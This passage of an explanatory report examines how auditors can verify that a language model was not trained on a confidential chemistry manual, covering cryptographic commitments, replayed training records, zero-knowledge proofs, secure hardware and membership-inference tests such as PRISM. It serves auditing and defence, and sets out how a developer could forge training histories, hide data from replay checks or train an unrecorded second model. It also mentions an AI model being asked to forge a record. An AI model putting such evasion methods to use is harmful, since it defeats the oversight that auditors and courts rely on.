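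## Can records of the training run prove that a source was left out?

Searching the chemistry company's dataset proves little if the company trained the model on a different one. It could let an expert search clean data without disclosing the data it used. To rule this out, the company needs records that link the searched data to the finished weights. In one case, though, it needs no record of the data.

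### Weights older than the source

Suppose the company finished its model in January 2026 and the firm wrote its manual in March. A model can't learn from a text that doesn't exist yet, so the company only has to prove the date of its weights.

It can do this with a cryptographic *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short string, usually 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. In January the company computes the hash of its weights and publishes it, perhaps in a newspaper, or sends it to a time-stamping service that signs it along with the date. The hash is then a *commitment*, which reveals nothing useful about the weights but prevents the company from later swapping them for others. If the firm sues in 2027, the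 company gives the weights to the court's expert, who computes the hash again and checks whether it matches the original.

This is very strong evidence that the model did not learn from the manual. If no draft of the manual existed in January either, it rules out the model having learned the contents indirectly, through quotations, paraphrases or former employees who rate its answers. Prosecutors similarly seal evidence before a suspect testifies so that they can later show it did not come from the testimony.

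The company still has to show that customers use the weights it committed to. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights, which changes the hash, so the company should commit to the released version too. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar suggest in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) that the cloud provider running the model compare the hashes and refuse to run a model that doesn't match. If the developer runs the model on its own machines, a verifier who holds the committed weights can send the same secret questions to their copy and the developer's, then compare the output probabilities.

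*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a developer commits to a model's weights before an auditor chooses the test texts. The developer then proves how well the model does on those texts without revealing the weights. If the texts were written after the commitment, the score can't come from having trained on them. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, so it can't show whether the model trained on a source that existed before then.

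Most disputes are about such sources, and in those cases the developer has to account for the data.

### Committing to a dataset

The company could publish a hash of its whole dataset before training. A more useful commitment is a *Merkle tree*. The company hashes every document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, until a single hash, the root, is left. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that such commitments let the developer later reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they match the commitment. To show that a document is among a billion others, the company reveals the document and about 30 hashes that connect it to the root.

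It is harder to show that a document is missing. The company can sort the hashes before it builds the tree, then reveal the two neighboring hashes that the manual's hash would fall between if it were there. This works if somebody has checked the sorting, but it rules out only an exact copy of the whole manual. If nobody has checked the sorting, or if the aim is to rule out excerpts and altered copies too, someone has to search all the training data.

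The commitment also doesn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset. The company could commit to a clean dataset and then train on another one.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a *proof of training data* as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced particular weights. The procedure should nearly always pass an honest developer and fail one that lies about its data, even if the dishonest developer uses as much computing power to deceive the verifier as anyone realistically could.

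In their version, the developer hands over a *training transcript*. It contains the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. The researchers therefore proposed cheaper checks:

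1. **Retrain a few segments.** The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for that segment, and sees whether the weights end up close to the next checkpoint. They won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.
2. **Test what each checkpoint remembers.** Models briefly overfit to whatever they have just seen. Their loss on those texts drops more than their loss on texts held back from training, and the difference shrinks again as training continues. The verifier looks for this pattern in a 1% sample of each segment's data.
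3. **Fix the starting weights and the order of the data.** The developer derives both from a hash of the dataset. If it changes one character of the data, it gets different starting weights and a different order, neither of which it can choose.

Without any retraining, these checks cost about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run.

The rule about starting weights was prompted by attacks on an earlier idea, *proof of learning*, which researchers proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they own a model. The owner presents checkpoints, and the verifier repeats the training between some of them. Other researchers soon found ways to make false records that passed, for example by choosing "random" starting weights close to the finished model, or by designing data that pushed the weights toward it. Proof of learning only has to stop thieves who spend less than the original training cost,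 but a developer hiding a restricted source has already paid for the real run and may be willing to pay as much again for a false record.

Choi and colleagues tried their checks on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and found that removed data is much easier to detect than added data. If a developer lists texts that it skipped, the next checkpoint won't have memorized them, and the memory test detected this even when only 5% of a segment was missing. When a developer secretly adds texts, the verifier doesn't know what to test for, and the memory test didn't detect the additions when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code. The researchers could still detect them because the weights moved unusually far in that segment and retraining didn't reproduce the next checkpoint.

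The firm is in the harder position because a developer that trained on the manual, and denies doing so, has added data. The manual might come to 250,000 tokens. Each of the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 experiment used 491,520 tokens, so the manual would fill about half of one update. The smallest addition in the experiment was about 25 million tokens, 100 times the length of the manual. The researchers acknowledge that their checks miss small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

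### How Training Witnesses works

*Training Witnesses*, which Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma published in September 2026, tries to close this gap by recording every update. In the GPT-2 experiment there was one checkpoint for every thousand. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. **The opening record.** It contains hashes of the starting weights and of the program that carries out each update, and a random number for this run only. The system also measures the size of the program, because a developer could otherwise hide training text inside it.
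2. **The data.** For each update, the system hashes the whole batch. It also computes a short hash for every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, which is 32 in the paper's sample code.
3. **The weights.** The system records a compact summary, or *sketch*, of the weights before and after the update.
4. **The replay.** Once the result is on record, a calculation based on the record's own hash decides whether to check this update. If so, the system repeats it with the declared data and compares the outcome. The developer can't know in advance which updates it will have to repeat.
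5. **The chain.** The system signs the record of each update and includes a hash of the previous record. It uses each signing key once and then replaces it, so nobody can go back and rewrite an earlier link.

The sketch is there because copying billions of weights after every update would take too much time and space. The system multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with fewer columns, and hashes the much smaller product. Suppose a forger changes one row of weights by an amount $\delta$. The sketch stays the same only if

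$$\delta Q = 0$$

If $Q$ has $l$ columns, this is practically impossible unless the forger changes at least $l+1$ weights in the row. Changing more weights makes it more likely that a replay, which also compares one randomly chosen weight, will find a difference.

To check whether the manual was in the data, the firm computes the same short hashes for every 32-token run in the manual and looks for them in the record. The project's website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that never misses a stored hash but sometimes reports one that was not stored. Such errors are acceptable here because a false alarm leads only to a closer look.

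The system needs both the hash search, which finds the manual if the company declared it as training data, and the replay, which is supposed to find it if the company didn't.

### What it achieved and what it assumes

The researchers trained models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights and replayed 1% of the updates. They inserted, removed and replaced data, and the system detected almost every change large enough to matter for poisoning (planting data that makes a model misbehave). For the largest model, which they trained on two graphics processors (GPUs), recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. That is a small overhead for a check of this kind, although DeepSeek-V3 is over 300 times larger than this model.

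They also started from a finished, honestly trained model and tried to change its behavior on selected texts without changing the sketch, but found no way to change it much without detection. They then gave the AI model Kimi K3 a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid but false record, which it had not done after eight hours. This shows that the forgery isn't trivial, but one failed attempt by one model does not replace a professional security audit, which the researchers say they have not done.

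The weakest assumption is that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the program that signs the records. The program runs on the developer's own machines, where the developer controls everything else, including the memory and the training code. The paper protects the program by *obfuscation*, scrambling it so that people can't easily understand or alter it, but a determined company with good engineers might defeat this protection. The formal version replaces the obfuscated program with cryptographic proofs, which would remove this worry but make the system slower.

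The developer also has to disclose the starting and finished weights to the verifier. The paper's approach protects against a false claim that a text was left out only if the developer discloses its training data as well. When only the weights are public, the approach protects against undeclared additions, such as test questions. These cases overlap, since a manual that the company added secretly would fall under both, but a company that wants its exclusion claim checked should expect to disclose its training data.

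### How many false updates escape

If the system replays each update with probability $p$, and a replay always exposes a false one, then a developer that falsifies $k$ updates gets caught with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 1\%$, the chance of exposing at least one false update is 1% if there is one, about 10% if there are ten, about 63% if there are a hundred, and 95% if there are about 300.

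Replaying a random 1% of updates works better for poisoning tests than for the firm. If the company puts the manual into a single large batch, it has to falsify only one update, and the check will miss that update 99 times out of 100. If it spreads the manual over 300 updates, the check will probably catch at least one. To catch a single false update with 95% probability, the system would have to replay 95% of all updates, which would nearly double the computation needed for training.

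However, a model trained on the manual only once, among half a million other tokens, may learn little from it. A company that wanted its model to learn the drying method would probably repeat the manual, and each repetition in another batch would raise the chance of exposure. Replay is therefore better at ruling out a large effect than at proving that the manual was not in the training data. A 10% chance of exposure would also deter some companies if the penalty were high enough.

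The formula overstates the chance of exposure if a forger finds a way to change the weights that leaves the sketch the same and keeps the rest of the training state correct. A replay would then expose the forger only if the one weight it compares had been altered. If the forger alters 1% of the weights each time, the chance of exposure falls from 1 in 100 per false update to 1 in 10,000, and it would take about 30,000 false updates to reach a 95% chance of exposure. The theorem in *Training Witnesses* guarantees only this weaker protection. Ordinary training on secret text would change the sketch, though, and in the experiments the system caught added data about as often as the theory for ordinary cheating predicts.

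### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training, in which the developer proves that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset while keeping both the model and the data secret.

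*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that would suit the firm well. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then choose any calculation, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. The firm could ask for a search for passages from the manual, and the developer would not have to show anyone its data.

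The obstacle is computing time. To prove a computation, the developer has to write it as a huge set of equations and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a month of training on the same hardware would take more than 80 years.

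Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think they can avoid most of this computation by proving only random samples. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a recording device on the network cables hashes the traffic between machines. An auditor who doubts a step picks some of its numbers at random, and the developer repeats the step and proves that those numbers are right. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses all of them is at most $0.99^{4605}$, or about one in $10^{20}$.

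They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, mostly because the machines would have to produce exactly the same results every time. Nobody has built such a system. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only part of their weights for each token, so it would not cover DeepSeek-V3 or R1.

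The proposal also includes proofs about what the data contains. The developer would run a public classifier on a sample of the documents and prove that the share it flags is below a limit. That could work for a broad category such as biology, but not for one manual. If an auditor samples a million documents at random and finds no trace of the manual, the share of documents with such traces is probably below 3 in a million, but a dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to 3,000 of them. To show that the manual was left out, the developer would have to prove that it had searched every document.

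### Secure hardware

The developer can instead train inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which software it ran, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs to sign hashes of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model. Large datasets don't fit into the protected memory, so a developer could change a document on the disk after the system has measured it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each document at the moment the training program reads it. Because programs read documents in random order, it combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same product in any order:

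$$H = \prod_i h(d_i, i)$$

Here $h$ turns the document $d_i$ and its position number $i$ into a large number, and the system keeps only the remainder after dividing it by a fixed prime.

The signed hash identifies the dataset but doesn't show whether it contains the manual. The company could run a search program in the same protected environment and have the chip sign the result together with the dataset's hash. If that hash matches the one from training, the firm would know that the search covered the training data, without the company having to reveal it.

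Secure hardware is much faster than existing zero-knowledge proofs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, and they measured speed, not whether the protection holds. In its researchers' own tests, PAL\*M added less than 11% to the time taken by common operations, but preparing a dataset directly from disk took about 60% longer. They tested a full training proof only on a model with 124 million weights.

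*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise for developers whose hardware lacks such protection. They train on ordinary hardware and record evidence as they go, and a protected processor later recomputes selected parts of the training run.

All of this depends on trusting the hardware manufacturers. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and they don't consider physical attacks or leaks through side effects such as timing. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company might accept those assumptions, but they are harder to accept when the suspect owns the building where the chips are. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that rival governments can't base an agreement on chips that a few firms design in secret.

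| Method | Extra cost | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with spot checks | At least 1.3% of the training compute, for the verifier | Data, code and checkpoints | That no forgery passes the tests |
| Chained record with replay | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Starting and finished weights, hashes, and the data if the developer claims exclusion | An obfuscated program on the developer's machines |
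| Existing zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times as long per fine-tuning step | Only the statement and its proof | The cryptography and the software |
| Sampled zero-knowledge proofs | 2–10% (estimate) | Hashes and the model's approximate size | The cryptography and a recording device on the network |
| Secure hardware | 10–13% more time | Signed hashes | The chipmakers, and that nobody tampers with the chips |

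Secure hardware is currently the only realistic choice for a company that wants to keep a large model's training data secret. A company willing to give a verifier access to its data can get good evidence from a chained record without having to trust the chipmakers.

### What a perfect record leaves open

Even if a record is complete and unforged, the data may contain the manual's contents in reworded form. The hash search in *Training Witnesses* finds only exact runs of tokens, so it misses a copy with one token changed in every 32, or a forum post that retells the drying method. A verifier with access to the data can also search by meaning, though such searches have limits too.

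A record of one training run also doesn't show what the starting weights already contained. If the run starts from random weights, a verifier can confirm this with a statistical test or, better, by deriving them from an agreed seed. But many companies start from somebody else's trained model. *Training Witnesses* gives the verifier the starting weights and assumes that the developer can't hide unlimited information in them undetected. That assumption is reasonable for random weights, but nobody can tell by inspecting billions of trained weights whether they contain the drying method. The company would need an equally good record of the earlier training run, and of any run before that, back to random weights. PAL\*M lets developers link signed statements in this way. If the original developer kept no record, the company can account only for its own training.

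Finally, the company may do some training outside the record. If it trains the finished model further on the manual and releases the result, a comparison of hashes will reveal the change. But it could instead train a second model on the manual, have that model write practice questions, and declare the questions as ordinary data, all without making any entry in the record false.

To prevent this, someone would have to monitor the computers as well as the declared run. Researchers are working on such monitoring for international agreements about AI. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes ways to check that a data center isn't secretly training a frontier model (one of the most advanced). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would record a data center's network traffic and rerun random samples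 of its computing work in rooms without outside connections.

Such systems are meant for places with thousands of chips, but a second model needs very little computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Training a model with 13 billion weights on a manual of 250,000 tokens therefore takes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, which a modern GPU can do in about a minute. The company could do it on a single computer that no verifier knows about.

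## Can tests on the finished model show that it never saw the source?

Even if the chemistry company kept no record of its training run, or refuses to share what it has, an outsider can still measure how well the finished model predicts passages from the firm's manual. Statistical tests that use a model's behavior to guess whether given data was in its training set are called *membership inference*. Most start from the loss. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so a surprisingly low loss on a page of the manual suggests that the model was trained on that page.

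A model can predict some text well without having seen it, though. Any chemistry model will do well on "cool to room temperature," for example. The tester therefore has to know what loss to expect from a model that never saw the page, which is very hard to find out.

### Why a positive result proves less than it seems to

Statisticians measure how surprising a result is with a *p-value*, the chance of a result at least that extreme if some assumption, the *null hypothesis*, were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the company left the manual out of the training data. If only one in a hundred models trained without the manual would have so low a loss on it, the p-value is 0.01. A tester who makes an accusation whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly accuse 1% of innocent companies, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The test's power is a separate number, the chance that it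 detects the manual when the company did use it.

Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish a test's false-alarm rate for a large commercial model. They imagine a company that collects its training data, including the manual, and then flips a coin to decide whether to delete the manual before training. The false-alarm rate is the share of models trained after the manual is deleted that the test would still flag. Measuring it would require training many such models. Outsiders lack the data and settings to do that, and even the company could hardly afford it.

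Testers usually check how often the test flags documents that the model can't have seen, instead of running the test on other models. Often these documents date from after the company collected its data. But newer texts differ from older ones in subject and style, and the test may respond to that. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They scored each test by the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they stopped matching the two groups of texts for date and vocabulary, one test's score on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31.

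Perfectly matched texts wouldn't solve the problem either. They show how one model behaves on many texts, while the false-alarm rate depends on how many models trained without the manual would still predict it well. Suppose half of all models trained without the manual predict it well, and all of them predict the comparison texts badly. The comparison would suggest that the test never raises a false alarm, when it does so half the time.

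An author might test whether a model trained on her published book by comparing how well it predicts that text with how well it predicts drafts she never released. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because other web pages in its training data mention him. This objection is weaker for a confidential manual that hardly anyone discusses.

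Another problem with drafts is that authors usually choose the better wording. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from classic novels and replaced one word in each with a near-synonym. Models predicted the original more easily in more than 90% of pairs. The advantage was about as large for sentences that appeared once in the training data as for those that appeared a hundred times, so it mostly reflected the author's word choice rather than memorization by the model.

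### Three kinds of evidence that do work

Zhang and colleagues think an accuser can get sound evidence from canaries, from watermarks or from extraction.

For a canary, the owner puts a random string into the document before anyone can copy it. A news site might give each article a random nine-digit number. The tester computes the model's loss on the real number and on the numbers the site could have chosen instead, and sees where the real one ranks. A model that never trained on the article has no reason to favor the real number. If there were $N$ possible numbers, the chance that the real one comes among the $k$ with the lowest loss is therefore

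$$P(\text{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

The tester doesn't need to train any other models, because the site chose the string at random. The test works only if the string is so meaningless that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

A *watermark* spreads similar randomness through the prose. A secret key sorts words into "green" and "red" lists, and the owner's text uses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference. Zhang and colleagues report that detection works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Watermarked text can easily reach that share when someone fine-tunes a model on a small collection, but one manual makes up a far smaller share of a training set with trillions of words.

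*Extraction* means getting the model to recite the text. If a tester tries $P$ prompts and the text is one of $U$ roughly equally plausible continuations, a model that never trained on it has at most about a $P/U$ chance of producing it by luck. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence that a model saw a particular source, because few other continuations are plausible. ChatGPT, however, continued the opening of a New York Times report about Russian bounties word for word, when countless other sentences could have followed. A long recitation like this shows that the text reached the model in some form, though not necessarily as an exact copy, since models have completed texts whose exact copies researchers had deleted from the training data.

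### What a negative result is worth

The company wants to show the opposite, and for that the test's power matters most. Write $U$ for "the company used the manual" and $N$ for "it did not." If the model passes, meaning that the test raises no alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(U \mid \text{pass})}{P(N \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(U)}{P(N)} \times \frac{1 - \text{power}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

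Suppose the odds are even at the start and the false-alarm rate is 1%.

| Power of the test | Chance that the company used the manual, after a pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model used the source, and that a model that never used it would pass the test 99% of the time. If the test catches 90% of models that did use the source, a pass lowers that chance to $0.10/(0.10+0.99)$, or about 9%. If it catches only 10%, a pass barely lowers it. If other evidence had already put the chance of use at 90%, a pass on the better test would lower it only to 48%.

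As long as the false-alarm rate is small, its exact value hardly affects these results. A company could advertise that its test almost never flags a model wrongly, but a pass might still be no evidence that the model never saw the source, because the test almost never flags any model. A company that chooses its own test also has a reason to pick a weak one.

Most current tests fall near the top of the table. Shi and colleagues ran 15 standard tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the tests caught an average of 10% of the texts from the main phase of training, and the best caught 17%. If there was a 50% chance that the model had trained on a text, and the best test doesn't flag it, that chance falls to 47%.

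These averages hide large differences between kinds of text. With the largest model, one test detected 48% of scientific papers but only 12% of general web pages. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, several tests separated training problems from others almost perfectly. A negative result could therefore be some evidence that a model didn't train on a mathematics benchmark, but a tester can't assume that the tests would work as well on a laboratory manual.

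Tests that train many comparison models should do better. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) tried one on models with up to 1 billion weights in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It could detect training texts, but it scored below 0.7 on the same scale in practical settings.

The number of copies also matters, though one study found only a slight effect. Nik Khah counted how often each of 747 sentences from six novels appeared in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The two datasets contained the sentences in different proportions, so the study could compare a model from each family on the same sentence and test whether the one trained on it more often predicted it better. It did, but the correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

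A clear signal appeared only for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Even for those lines, it was hard to separate the effect of exposure from that of fame, because people quote and discuss them so widely. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and bigger models memorize more. Still, a confidential manual that leaked once or twice would leave a very faint signal by comparison.

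A manual contains thousands of sentences, so a tester could add up their faint traces instead of relying on one sentence, as with a novel. An earlier test of whole datasets attempts this, but when Shetty and colleagues tried it on five datasets that a model had trained on, it detected only two at the usual 5% threshold.

### PRISM, a test for non-membership

Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan therefore designed PRISM, a test they presented in March 2026, to look for positive evidence that a model has not seen a set of documents. They reason that two models that have never seen the documents will mostly agree on which ones are hard to predict. If one model then trains on them, the hardest documents become easier for it to predict, which changes how it ranks the documents by difficulty.

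PRISM ranks documents by a score called Min-K%++. For each token $x_t$ in a document, it takes the log probability that the model gave to that token and compares it with what the model expected at that point:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The document's score is the average of $z_t$ over the K% of tokens with the lowest values, which are the ones the model predicted least well.

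To test the idea, the researchers further trained a copy of Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million weights, on several small datasets mixed into 6 billion tokens of other text. They then compared the original and the copy with Pythia-1b, a larger model that had not been trained on those datasets. On ArXiv papers, the rank correlation with Pythia-1b was 0.82 for the original and 0.45 for the copy. On Wikipedia, it was 0.84 for the original and 0.25 for the copy.

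A verifier with a real model has only one version of it and can't tell whether a correlation of, say, 0.6 is high or low. PRISM makes a substitute for the missing comparison:

1. The verifier picks a *reference model* $R$ that did not train on the source, for example because it is older than the source.
2. The verifier trains a copy of $R$ on the source and also trains it to imitate the output probabilities of the model under test, $M$. The result is the *distilled reference*, $R_S$, which is meant to approximate what $M$ would look like if it had trained on the source.
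3. All three models score every document, and the verifier computes the difference between two rank correlations: $$\hat{\Delta} = \rho(R, M) - \rho(R_S, M)$$
4. The verifier draws 10,000 new samples from the documents, with repetition, and recomputes the difference each time. The p-value is roughly the share of samples in which it is zero or negative.

If $M$ ranks the documents more like the reference model that did not train on them than like the one that did, $\hat{\Delta}$ is positive. PRISM clears $M$ if the p-value is below 0.05.

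The results look very good at first. Shetty and colleagues tested four unexposed models on eight datasets, and PRISM cleared them in all 32 cases, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. PRISM never cleared the exposed model on its training data, where the p-values ran from 0.113 to 1. When they tested the exposed model on documents it had not trained on, drawn from the same eight sources, PRISM cleared it for seven of the eight. This suggests that the test can distinguish particular documents from others of the same kind.

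### Does PRISM's p-value limit wrongful clearances?

PRISM could clear more than 5% of models that did train on the source, even though it requires p < 0.05. The 5% limit would hold if every such model had a true difference of zero or less, which is the null hypothesis that PRISM rejects when it clears a model. But the researchers' own exposed model had a positive difference on five of the eight datasets. On ArXiv it correlated 0.447 with the plain reference and 0.393 with the distilled one. PRISM didn't clear it there only because the sample of documents was too small to exclude a difference of zero. With four times as many documents and the same correlations, the p-value would fall from 0.113 to about 0.01, and PRISM would wrongly clear the model.

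The resampling accounts for chance in which documents the verifier had, but not for how well the distilled reference imitates an exposed $M$, which seems to be the larger source of error. When Shetty and colleagues used two reference models smaller than the exposed one, PRISM wrongly cleared it in six of eight tests. This is worrying for tests of leading commercial models, because any open model old enough to serve as the reference will probably be much smaller.

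They also chose the distillation settings by looking at the exposed model, picking values at which PRISM would not clear it on Wikipedia text. A verifier who doesn't know whether a model was exposed can't tune the test this way. The settings also worked on the eight other datasets, which is some reassurance, though the exposed model was the same one throughout.

Counting wrongful clearances gives a better estimate of the error rate. PRISM made none in eight attempts with the recommended references. Even if those attempts were independent, a true error rate as high as 31% would produce no errors 5% of the time. At that rate, a clearance would lower a 50% chance that the model used the source to about 24%. This is useful evidence, but it is much weaker than a p-value of 0.0001 seems to imply.

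PRISM also might not detect light exposure. In the experiment, the ArXiv papers made up about one token in 37,000 of the additional training. A manual of 250,000 tokens would make up about one token in 59 million of DeepSeek-V3's training data. Larger models memorize more, which could partly offset this difference, but nobody has tested whether it does. If the exposure were too light to disturb the ranking, PRISM would give the same tiny p-value as for a model that never saw the manual. This is a real possibility, because Min-K%++ did no better than chance on ordinary training data in the tests on OLMo 2.

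The researchers acknowledge that PRISM can't handle cases where only part of the source was in the training data. Suppose 5 of the manual's 100 sections leaked, and training moved each of them 30 places toward the easy end of the ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings would still be about 0.97.

Exposure this light might not matter if it left the model nearly unchanged. PRISM's result would then be better evidence that the manual had almost no effect on the model than that it was not in the training data. But the drying temperatures might be in one of the five leaked sections, and a ranking of the whole manual would hardly show whether the model had learned them.

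### Planting canaries to measure the power

To measure a test's power, the tester needs texts that the model definitely trained on, in a known number of copies. An auditor can arrange this if the company cooperates before training. The auditor writes 200 invented manual pages, each with its own random string, and picks 100 of them at random. The company includes those 100 once each in the training data, and the auditor keeps the other 100 private.

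After training, the auditor runs the test on all 200 pages. If it flags 90 of the 100 pages that went in, its power to detect a page seen once is about 90%, and probably between 83% and 94%. The share of held-back pages it flags gives the false-alarm rate. A negative result on the real manual is then some evidence that the model never saw it, at least if the invented pages resemble the manual and any leak would have happened at a similar point in training.

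Nik Khah says this kind of controlled planting is one experiment that could settle how exposure affects the loss, but notes that it requires a training run. A company that is already about to train a model can do it at almost no extra cost. The auditor should hide the invented pages among ordinary documents and keep the list secret. Otherwise the company could train on those pages repeatedly and make the test look more sensitive than it is.

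The firm can prepare too, by putting a different random string on each of the manual's 400 pages. If a model never trained on the manual, each real string is equally likely to rank anywhere among its alternatives, so the average position should be close to 50%. Chance would rarely move that average by more than 3 percentage points. An average of 46% or lower would come up only about 3 times in 1,000, even if no single string looked suspicious. Pooling results in this way would also make the auditor's test more powerful.

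All this depends on the strings staying attached to the text. A forum post that retells the text won't include them, and a company might strip out odd-looking strings before training. In either case, the canary test would find nothing, but the model might still know the drying method.

A developer's random choices during its own training can serve a similar purpose. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of one model's training data to test whether another model was trained independently of it. This test is more relevant to accusations of distillation.

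### Failed extraction

A company may report that its engineers tried and failed to make the model recite the manual. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because models can't recite most of what they train on. In the experiment with deleted texts, the original model failed to complete more than 99% of its training documents, assuming they averaged 1,000 tokens.

Models recite more when they are larger, when the text appeared more often in their training data, and when the prompt is longer, according to earlier work that Nik Khah summarizes. Fine-tuning also affects recitation, as the experiments with *The Handmaid's Tale* showed. A company that had fine-tuned its model only on machine-written stories might have concluded in good faith that the book wasn't in the training data.

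Failure to extract the source's text could be useful evidence that the model never saw it, if the engineers first showed that their prompts recover planted pages that the model saw as often as it would have seen the source. Without that check, the extraction may have failed because of the prompts rather than because the source was missing from the training data.

### Forged training histories

Thudi and colleagues showed that training records can be forged, a problem even for a perfect test. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) turns this kind of forgery into a defense for developers. When someone claims that a model was trained on a certain example, the developer answers with a *proof of repudiation*, a training history that leaves the example out and still arrives at almost the same weights.

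To construct a repudiation, the developer finds each batch in the real training history that contains the example. For each such batch, it tries 200 random batches without the example and keeps the one whose weight update is closest to the real update. Kong and colleagues did this for small image models. They produced valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They judged validity partly by whether membership tests gave the same answers for the original and the forged model.

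If training with an example and training without it lead to the same weights, the weights can't show which one happened. Accusers can then no longer be certain that the example was in the data. But this doesn't help an honest company much, because a training history without the example doesn't prove innocence if a dishonest company could present the same kind of history.

A forged history also doesn't establish *no effect*, which is a claim about the model that the normal training procedure would have produced without the manual. The forger picks batches because they push the weights to where the manual had already pushed them, and the normal procedure would almost never pick such batches.

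Kong and colleagues also found that the method fails for unusual examples, because no combination of other data has a similar effect on the weights. MNIST has thousands of similar images of the digit 7, but there may be no close match for a manual that describes a secret way of drying catalysts. Forging is therefore probably hardest for the sources that people most want to protect.

Here too, replaying the steps exposes the forgery in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* compared the errors in forged steps with the tiny differences that appear when someone honestly repeats a step on the same or another chip. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times larger than those differences. According to the paper, an exact match is so hard to find because the forger needs a batch of real data, such as images with whole-number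 pixel values, even though infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers may produce the same update.

The gap was much smaller when the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100 and training used low-precision numbers, as it often does for large models. The error was then sometimes no larger than the honest differences. Replacing one example is closer to the case of a single leaked document, and the largest model in these experiments had under 6 million weights, so the reply isn't yet established for language models. A verifier can do better by repeating the steps on the same hardware and software with all sources of randomness switched off. Honest steps then match exactly, so any error is suspicious. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes further defenses against known forging methods.

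All of these defenses require a training history to replay, so they are no help to somebody who has only the finished weights.

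## Would the model have the capability without the source?

If a search finds a page of the manual in the chemistry company's training data, the company can no longer claim non-membership. It can still claim *no dependence*, meaning that a model trained without the manual would have answered the 200 questions on catalysts about as well. The most direct way to check this is to train a model without the manual and test it on the same questions.

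### Training a twin

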